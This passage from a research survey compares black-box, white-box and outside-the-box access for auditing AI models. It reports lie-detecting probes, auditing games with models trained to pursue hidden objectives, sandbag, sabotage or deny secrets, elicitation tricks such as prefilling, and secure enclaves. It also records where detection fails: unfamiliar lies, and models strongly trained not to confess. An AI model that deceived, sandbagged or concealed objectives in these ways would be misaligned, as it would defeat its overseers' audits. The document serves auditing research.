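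The researchers scored the probe by *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. When the probe received only the yes-or-no decisions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however much data or compute it had. Some classifiers would approve an applicant whom others would reject, so a rejection alone isn't suspicious unless the auditor knows how this particular classifier behaves.

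Revealing more of the classifier raised the AUROC unevenly. These are the average gains over all amounts of data and compute:

| What the probe also receives | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| The raw score behind the decision | 0.08 |
| The last hidden layer (nearest the output) | 0.06 |
| The middle hidden layer | Almost nothing |
| The first hidden layer (nearest the input) | 0.05 |

The first hidden layer may help because it keeps details of the substitute applicant that later layers drop. Together the gains raise the average to only about 0.69, but it includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which barely beat guessing. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier, while more compute rarely helped.

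The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In a variation of the experiment, the researchers chose as the substitute the most similar applicant with the opposite decision, regardless of confidence. These substitutes were borderline cases with raw scores near zero, and the auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

The result of 0.50 applies to an auditor who judges one answer at a time from an unfamiliar model. Black-box auditors may still catch a dishonest company by other methods. For example, Godinot and colleagues' planted questions can expose false answers without access to the model's internals.

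The white-box results may be too optimistic, because the company in this experiment hands over the real activations for the substitute applicant. A company that falsifies answers might also falsify activations. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder, since the company would have to fake many layers that lead to the reported output, but they didn't test it. They also rescaled each classifier's activations using all of its responses, including those in the test, which an auditor with only a few queries couldn't do.

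### Lies told by language models

The third task uses four language models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. They have between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The transcripts come from *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a collection of lies and honest replies by language models.

Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on the simplest kind of lie in the collection. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. For example, when Llama was told to deceive the user and asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, it answered that Bishkek is a kind of Kyrgyz cooking. The collection includes only statements that the model classifies correctly when it isn't told to lie.

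The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt. At the lowest access level, it gets the reply as compressed word counts. The next level adds eight probability statistics, such as the average log-probability of the words in the reply. The remaining levels add activations from six depths of the model, starting near the output. The table gives the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

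| Access | 100 transcripts | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Over the whole experiment, the first hidden layer added about 0.13 and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers and about 0.06 with them.

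Computing power made little difference. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035, and plain logistic regression did about as well as the best neural network in almost every case. Fitting a probe at one level of access took less than half a minute on average on a single graphics processor.

The gain from the first hidden layer is partly due to the crude way the text was read, since the probe can't determine from word counts whether Bishkek is a city. An auditor who looked up such facts could catch nearly every lie in this part of the collection from the reply alone, because the lies are the wrong answers.

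Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may also have partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. They withheld the system prompt from the probe, but the language model was given that prompt when they collected its activations. If the probe did learn to recognise the instruction, an auditor could get the same information by reading the system prompt, which AL1 access already includes.

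### What a hidden layer is worth in transcripts

In these results, an auditor with 100 labelled transcripts and the text and probabilities of each reply achieves an average AUROC of 0.73. Adding access to one hidden layer raises the average to 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 achieved by instead increasing the number of transcripts thirtyfold, to 3,000.

The average conceals large differences between the models:

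| Model | AUROC with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts | Transcripts needed to match it without hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.85 | About 1,000 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | About 3,000 |
| Llama | 0.94 | More than 3,000 (0.92 at 3,000) |
| Qwen | 0.98 | More than 3,000 (0.88 at 3,000) |

With Mistral, ten times the data roughly makes up for not having access to the layer, but with Qwen, no amount of data that the researchers tried comes close. Goyal and colleagues therefore warn that an access requirement calibrated on one model may be wrong for another.

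With one layer and 100 transcripts, the auditor gains slightly more from 80 extra transcripts than from the other five layers. The extra transcripts raise the average from 0.924 to 0.944, while the extra layers raise it to 0.941. A developer that won't reveal deeper layers could therefore compensate this auditor with more transcripts, at least for this kind of lie. An access level between Charnock and colleagues' AL2 (token probabilities) and AL3 (all activations), with activations from one layer, would have provided most of the benefit here.

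The transcripts also need labels. The researchers could produce thousands of labelled transcripts because they knew which statements were true and which instruction the model had received. An auditor looking for lies that nobody asked the model to tell would have to establish what the model believed before labelling any reply a lie, so each labelled transcript would take much more work.

The AUROC figures in both tables are averages over 64 runs, but the contour maps use only the run that scored best on the test data. A real auditor couldn't choose a probe this way without already knowing the right answers. With a probe of 2,000 parameters and 3,000 transcripts, the text-only score for Mistral is 0.81 in the best run and 0.78 on average. Choosing the best run also inflates the scores of unstable probes most, because their scores vary most between runs, so exchange rates read from the maps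 are less reliable than those calculated from averages.

### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining them, on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. With 3,000 transcripts and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind used in training to 0.67 on the new ones. An AUROC of 0.67 means that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply only about two times in three.

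In one of the new settings, a user states a harmful purpose, such as building a biological weapon, and asks a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject. The model lies by choosing a different answer from the one it gives when the request is neutral. More access made detection worse for two of the three models tested. For Llama, the detection AUROC fell from 0.57 with text and probabilities to 0.49 with every hidden layer, and for Mistral it fell from 0.56 to 0.47. For Qwen it barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.74.

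These probes had to learn what the activations meant from lies that models were instructed to tell, whereas Blackwell's ideal decision maker already knows how to interpret the information it receives. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the eight probability statistics are general enough to be useful in other settings, while the activations contain more information specific to the lies used in training.

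In another setting, the model falsely claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question. Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.63 with text alone to 0.87 with full access, but it was only 0.62 when the test was limited to replies that denied knowledge, whether honestly or falsely. Much of the apparent success may therefore have come from distinguishing denials from admissions. The 0.62 figure is uncertain because the limited test included only 47 honest denials.

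The probes did better on the third kind, in which a model misdescribes its own character, for instance by calling itself selfish after consistently describing itself as supportive. With full access, they scored 0.81 on Llama and 0.79 on Gemma. This setting is closer to the training data because its system prompts can also tell the model to lie.

More transcripts of instructed lies improved detection of those lies but, on average, made detection of other kinds slightly worse. With full access, the average AUROC on the other kinds was about 0.70 for 100 to 300 transcripts and 0.67 for 3,000, although four of the eleven pairings of a model with a new test set improved. An exchange rate that holds for one kind of lie is therefore a poor guide for an auditor who doesn't know what kind to expect.

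Some of the shortfall may come from bad labels. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports label noise in the harm-pressure setting, the source of two of the three new kinds of lie. A model that picks a different letter may be lying, or it may have been unsure of the answer.

### How other lie detectors compare

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim's *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025) measured the value of internals differently, by testing how much a probe improved black-box monitors, which read only text. Goyal and colleagues summarise the result as a weak advantage for the white-box probes, which is less impressive than the gain of 0.13 in their own study. The starting point may explain some of the difference, because a probe has less to add to a monitor that can follow a conversation than to a word count.

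Parrack and colleagues also found that the probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deception, according to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The probes may have been responding to the difference between factual and imaginative writing. An auditor who used them on a model that writes stories would get many false alarms.

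Natarajan and colleagues tested how much a probe's design affects its performance by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2, a smaller model, using pairs of prompts that told it to be honest or deceptive. The choice of prompts explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7 per cent for which of three layers the probe read. On lies told under pressure about known facts, the standard prompts gave an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, while prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.70. They selected the latter probe by trying all the candidates on the test dataset, so 0.70 is optimistic. Still, the gap suggests that a poor score for a given level of access may be due to the probe rather than the access. They recommend separate probes for separate kinds of deception.

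Lie detectors commonly fail on unfamiliar lies. Kretschmar and colleagues found in *Liars' Bench* that existing detectors systematically miss some kinds of lie, especially lies that can't be identified from the transcript alone. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a different method in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples across twelve settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

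On unfamiliar lies, fine-tuning a model worked barely better than simply asking the same model about them, and asking a larger model often worked better. Fine-tuning requires deeper access than asking, but here that access gained very little. However, Hopkins and colleagues distrust even their best labels. About a quarter of the labels changed when they had GPT-5 check candidate lies against the full record.

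Cooney and colleagues tried to solve the labelling problem by training 13 models to lie about something they demonstrably believed. The models reason about a secret in their chain of thought and deny it in their replies. One set, for instance, infers the user's gender and uses it, then denies knowing it. The researchers also checked whether the models acted on these beliefs in new situations.

One study compared four lie detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, where 0.5 is chance. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, two probes that read activations fell to 0.52 and 0.65, and a detector that used output probabilities fell to 0.50. The fourth detector, a judge that read the chain of thought, still scored 0.82.

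Cooney and colleagues point out that that judge had an advantage, because they had used the chain of thought to confirm that the models were lying. The judge could fail on a model whose written reasoning didn't reveal its secret. But when the reasoning does reveal a lie, access to the chain of thought, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL1, can be more useful to an auditor than access to activations.

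Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results from activations in a similar setting. They compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one of them was lying. They removed the chain of thought, leaving transcripts with the same structure. An auditor reading only these denials couldn't have told which model was lying. A probe that read activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At its chosen threshold, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

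The probe read six layers at once. The researchers trained it on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, which were far more varied than Goyal and colleagues' instructed lies. Nearly all of these transcripts contain the evidence that shows whether a statement is false, so their labels don't depend on which model is being examined. An auditor could reuse them on each new model, but would still need the developer to run them and provide the activations.

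## Auditing games in which teams with different access look for a planted flaw

The lie-detecting probes in the last section were built to find a problem chosen in advance, using labelled examples of it. An auditor examining an unreleased model usually doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. *Auditing games* test that kind of search. One group of researchers trains a flaw into a model, and another group, or an automated auditor, tries to find it without being told what it is. The first group can score the guesses because it knows what the flaw is. If auditors with different access examine the same model, their scores also suggest how much the access helped.

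Unlike a probe, a team looking for a planted flaw has to think of what might be wrong, out of a huge number of possibilities, and then decide whether the evidence is good enough to name it. A probe trained to detect lies won't detect that a model secretly favours one country's interests, even if this is clear from the activations.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model had learned *reward hacking*, which means pursuing whatever scores well in training instead of what the people who set the scores wanted. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights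 and training data succeeded, while the team limited to black-box access through a programming interface (API) failed.

The result suggests that deeper access helps, but the evidence is one failure among four teams. If one team was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, such as inexperience or bad luck, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team.

The comparison also combines white-box access (the weights) with outside-the-box access (the training data), and the auditor may need only one of them. If the training data include documents that describe the flaw, a text search might find it without anyone examining the model. If the data only contain examples of the flawed behaviour among thousands of ordinary ones, the auditor has to notice the pattern, and the model's activations might be more useful. To measure how much each kind of access helps, researchers would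 need to give some teams only the weights and others only the data.

Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't play again, so researchers have turned to language models as auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

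### Secrets that a model uses but denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box and white-box methods on the same models. They trained each model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that it had it, in three settings:

- *Secret word.* The model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- *Hidden instruction.* The prompt contains an encoded instruction, for example to reply in Polish. The model follows it but won't reveal what it says.
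- *User's gender.* The model's advice assumes that the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but the model claims not to know.

The auditor was a small language model that saw one exchange and the output of one tool, then guessed the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, so its task was easier than an open-ended search.

Two of the black-box methods changed which part of the conversation the model wrote. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. In *user persona sampling*, which Marks and colleagues introduced, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

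The white-box methods translated activations into text the auditor could read. The *logit lens* shows which words the model would be most likely to produce if its processing stopped at a middle layer. *Embedding similarity* lists the words whose internal representations most resemble the activations. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into features, many of which match recognisable concepts, and gives the auditor a description of each.

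The table shows the results of asking the model directly for its secret. The figures are percentages of correct guesses, except in the hidden-instruction setting, where GPT-4 rated the auditor's best of five guesses from 0 to 100.

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Also logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
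| Also embedding similarity | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Also sparse autoencoder descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Also prefilling | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Also user persona sampling | 7 | 97 | 98 |

Black-box methods easily performed best in two settings, and no method worked well on the secret word. The best white-box tool changed from one setting to the next. An auditor who relied on sparse autoencoder descriptions would have done well on gender and badly on the hidden instruction, and couldn't have known this in advance.

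A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations when it refuses. White-box tools did better on ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint. The best tool raised the auditor's success from 42 to 85 per cent on the secret word and from 52 to 85 per cent on gender. Cywiński and colleagues didn't try prefilling or user persona sampling on those requests, so they didn't compare the two kinds of method where white-box tools were strongest.

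"Black-box" access here also includes more than most contracts allow. Neither winning method reveals weights or activations, but Cywiński and colleagues note that sampling from a partly written user turn goes beyond standard API access. The evaluator in the invented case might not be allowed to write the start of an answer, and in these two settings that permission helped more than any white-box tool.

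### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test models, 56 in total. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. They trained each behaviour into the language model Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, again in two ways, one more effective than the other.

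The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. At the end of each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model in each set-up, for a total of 896 per set-up. The scoring was generous, since an investigation could succeed even if nine of the ten guesses were wrong. A real auditor would have to check all ten before reporting any.

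With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. Prefilling, user persona sampling and *text completion* (in which the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation) made almost no difference when the auditor used them by itself. They made a large difference when a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results:

| Tool with a helper model | Success rate (%) |
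|---|---|
| Text completion | 58.0 |
| User persona sampling | 53.2 |
| Prefilling | 51.6 |

None of the five white-box tools did as well. Three of them were the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder and an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two used *steering*, which adds a pattern to the activations to push the model towards honesty or confession. Among models with the weaker training against confession, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those trained on documents, but left it at about 34 per cent for those trained on conversations. Among models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

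The black-box advantage also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80 per cent of investigations of document-trained models, probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about itself reproduces parts of them when it continues raw text. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and strongly trained not to confess, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

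Results for individual behaviours show more clearly what a tool can add. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the easiest version, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with either prefilling or text completion and a helper. Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the auditor find it, but user persona sampling with a helper exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations on the models trained less strongly against confessing. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor followed this up.

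The experiment gave black-box tools an advantage unrelated to access, because the auditor could send the helper a hint about what to try next. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle returned readings only from the same 50 general prompts, so an auditor who began to suspect a bias about AI laws couldn't take a reading while the model discussed such a law. The results are therefore better evidence about these versions of the tools than about what an auditor could learn from activations.

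### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without running an investigation. In one test, they gave a language model all of the tool's output at once and asked for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, they told a judge what the behaviour was and asked whether each piece of output pointed to it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't make the auditor more successful, a difference they call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

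This was partly because the auditor made poor use of its tools. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered text completion without a helper, the auditor never used it. When it could prefill a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools could also mislead the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on these false leads. Its success rate with honesty steering was 22.3 per cent, well below its rate by chatting. Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester that puts models in risky scenarios, had a similar effect. When the auditor could read them, it asked the model far fewer questions of its own, and half of these investigations pursued suspicions taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

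Even with good evidence, the auditor sometimes drew the wrong conclusion. For the models that cheated on programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. It also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described one model's enthusiasm growing over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the auditor interpreted it as sycophancy.

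The judge in the second test had an easier task because it already knew the answer. A developer could show that a tool produces relevant evidence in nearly every case, but an outside evaluator with the same tool might still miss the flaw. The gap may narrow with auditors more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

### Games that also count false alarms

Every model in that benchmark had a planted flaw, so the auditor could not wrongly accuse a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game that included harmless models. A team of three or four people examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The team first had 160 person-hours in which it could prompt the models and read their activations but not train them. It identified one of the underperforming models,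 missed the other, and accused all three harmless ones.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught the model it had missed, which raised its score to two out of five, still below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Deeper access made underperformance easier to find. Probes on the activations were considerably more effective than black-box methods, and further training was more effective still. But the probes raised false alarms, and training sometimes improved the scores of harmless models, which made them look as if they had been deliberately underperforming. With only one team and so few models, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often each method would succeed.

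Auditors did much better in a later game. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence of how well these methods would work on models that had been.

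False alarms were also a problem in a game with much simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained 8 models to predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about the patient, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, and others reversed the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times by querying it, without knowing that any had planted flaws, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits of the flawed copies.

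It also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60 per cent of those failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but very small irregularities, while 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two unaltered neural networks. Its descriptions of them were hardly more accurate than those it had produced from queries, with a fit of 0.951 compared with 0.947, where 1 is perfect. Liu and Yang didn't test whether weights helped it find planted flaws. Queries are also unusually well suited to models like these, because each planted subgroup covered 6 to 13 per cent of patients, and even a hundred random queries would almost certainly include some of those patients. A language model accepts any text, and its flaw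 may depend on a single phrase that random queries would be unlikely to include.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Auditing games are informative about real audits only if planted flaws resemble those that arise by accident, and planted flaws may be easier to find. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces of their subject throughout its activations, even when the conversation is about something else. Cywiński and colleagues encountered this problem in an early draft of their paper. They had trained their models on a few hundred examples about a secret word, and the white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding it. They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in.

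Planting a flaw can also damage the model in ways that make it harder to study. *Pando* (2026) tests whether white-box tools help an automated auditor work out a rule trained into a language model, such as when to buy a car based on its attributes. It argues that tools that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of these models and found that many had become worse at ordinary conversation. Some gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, because they had learned to answer only yes or no.

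Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method that preserved more of their general abilities. The logit lens tended to improve more on models whose abilities recovered more, although this recovery explained only about a quarter of the variation in improvement. A white-box tool may therefore fail in a game because planting the flaw damaged the model, and it might do better on an undamaged one.

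Comparing tools on flaws that nobody planted avoids both problems. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an automated investigator read models' replies, mostly to real users' requests, and pick out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused the error. A complete investigation cost one or two dollars and required only the ability to send prompts.

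Karvonen and colleagues then asked another language model to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. They gave it the original exchange and, in some runs, access to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, the tool that had revealed unspoken awareness of testing in Anthropic's model. All three tools had helped auditors find planted flaws, but none improved these predictions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports no clear gains from activation oracles for automated auditors, but it bases this on work by Karvonen and colleagues.

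Their explanation is that a planted flaw tends to appear in the activations as something out of place. An auditor looking for a secret word can list the concepts that are active when the model begins its reply and pick out those that nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural mistake, however, is usually already in the prompt, as the names "max" and "min" were. The tools reported both the cause and the mistake but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder did so explicitly for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

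Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas that auditors can check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In all four, though, Anthropic's Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

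This test favours black-box access in one respect, because it includes only behaviours whose causes can be found by editing a prompt, which anyone who can send prompts can do without a white-box tool. Auditors most need white-box tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test. Nobody knows the right answers to those questions, so nobody can score the tools on them directly. Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure on easier questions as a bad sign, but allow that better tools, or access to the weights as well as the activations, might reveal the missing connections.

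## Prototypes for granting limited access without handing over the model

The white-box tools in these games ran on models whose weights the researchers already had. To use them on a closed model, an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission, and developers worry about what they might lose by granting it. Engineers have built tools that let an auditor get an answer about a model while keeping the model secret.

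### What developers fear from each kind of access

Copied weights are the most serious loss, because a developer can't take them back. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) collected this incident and others in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. They drew on three workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists, and Google supported the project.

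Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training a new model on its answers, a method called *distillation*. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this by querying OpenAI's models automatically on a large scale. Researchers have also extracted part of a commercial language model and some of the training data of GPT-2, an older model.

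Attackers can also target an evaluator's login. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to copy large amounts of data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes how similar thefts could happen during an evaluation, such as when an evaluator stores a password carelessly or falls for a fake login page. Stealing a login in these ways takes far less skill than a *side-channel attack*, in which someone infers secrets from a computer's timing or power use.

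Of the incidents above, only the LLaMA leak came from access granted to outside researchers, who had received the model itself. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples aren't necessarily specific to evaluations and that some of the threats they list are still hypothetical.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues organise these fears in a table called the Access–Risk Matrix. Each row is something an evaluator might access: the model's answers, its internals (with separate rows for reading and changing them), its configuration, training data, test results, connected tools or computing infrastructure. The columns are seven security risks and one possible outcome, *weaponisation* (using the model to cause real-world harm).

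A rating of "high" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and that an attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that it meaningfully helps an attacker, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. This is the row for reading a model's internals:

| Risk | Rating | How the access could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Someone copies the weights or the architecture |
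| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Medium | Design patterns reveal how the developer built the model |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | |
| Bypassing safety measures | Medium | Knowledge of the internals helps an attacker aim at weak points |
| Weaponisation | Medium | An attacker uses insights into the architecture |
| Accidental exposure | High | A badly configured storage folder exposes the weights |
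| Stolen credentials | Medium | An attacker gets a login to the research environment |
| Access that outlasts the agreement | Not applicable | |

Hurel and colleagues give prompting a medium rating for theft, because an attacker would have to distil the model, but a high rating for bypassing safety measures. Permission to change the internals has four high ratings, and they consider it the riskiest kind of access. They call all the ratings indicative, because the ratings rest partly on expert judgement and many incidents never become public.

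The last line of the table is hard to justify. A login for reading activations could outlast a contract as easily as one for sending prompts, and Hurel and colleagues themselves write that lingering access amplifies threats across every access type.

Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. Developers decide case by case, and their security requirements vary. The researchers recommend that developers assess an evaluator's security before granting access, limit the access to what the evaluation needs, and log each session. They also recommend credentials that expire automatically and a checklist at the end to catch dormant accounts. They rate access to computing infrastructure as the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke.

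An evaluator who has copied a model's weights can keep using them after their login is revoked, so the prototypes below try to ensure that the evaluator never has a copy.

### Sending code to the data

One way to provide de facto white-box access is an interface that runs the auditor's code and returns only the results. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, develops open-source software called PySyft for this purpose. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, explain how it works:

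1. The owner of a model or dataset uploads it along with a mock version, which has the same format but invented contents.
2. The auditor writes an evaluation in Python and tries it out on the mock version.
3. The auditor submits the code, with rules about which inputs it may use and who may see the output.
4. The owner's staff read the code and approve or reject it.
5. The software runs the approved code on the real model or data and sends back the result.

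In the invented case, the company could offer its logs in this way. The evaluator would write a program that counts how often the unreleased model deleted a failing test, try it on fake logs, and get back a single number from running it on the real logs. The evaluator would learn how common the behaviour was without reading any of the company's code.

Researchers can use the same approach to study activations. Tlaie and Farrell mention NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which support remote study of large models' internals. The model's architecture was fully visible in Trask and colleagues' own trial, and they suggest using NNsight so that an evaluator could propose a test without learning the architecture.

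The developer's reviewers have to notice if a program would leak secrets through its results. The auditor has to trust that the developer ran the program on the real model and didn't alter the output. If the test uses confidential questions, the auditor must also trust the developer not to read them.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, removes most of the auditor's need to trust the developer. It is a shielded part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read or change what runs inside. It also provides *attestation*, in which the chip signs a fingerprint of its loaded software with a key designed to be impossible to extract.

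Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit on this basis:

1. The enclave starts up from published software and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs the key together with the software's fingerprint.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published software.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
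4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. A public log receives a signed record that links the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data.

The auditor learns the model's score. Anyone else can verify that a model with that fingerprint achieved that score on that test, without seeing the model or the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their enclave had no graphics processor and little memory, so they compressed the model by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

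| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, processing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the enclave, compared with 8 minutes on the graphics processor, and costs about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost comes from lacking a graphics processor, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a graphics processor to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Trask and colleagues are more optimistic, citing a performance loss of less than 5 per cent for enclaves on NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor.

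Compression can also mislead the auditor, because proving that the compressed model came from the full one, as the enclave can, doesn't prove that the two behave alike. Here the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU. On another benchmark, it gave toxic answers in 2.4 per cent of cases, compared with 2.6 per cent for the full model. An auditor who saw only the compressed model would have underestimated the full model's knowledge, and might underestimate a dangerous ability in the same way.

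Everyone involved also has to trust the company that made the chip. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves with side-channel and other attacks. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that nobody has to rely on one maker's signature. But this would make a leak more likely, because a flaw in any of the chips could expose the model and the test.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

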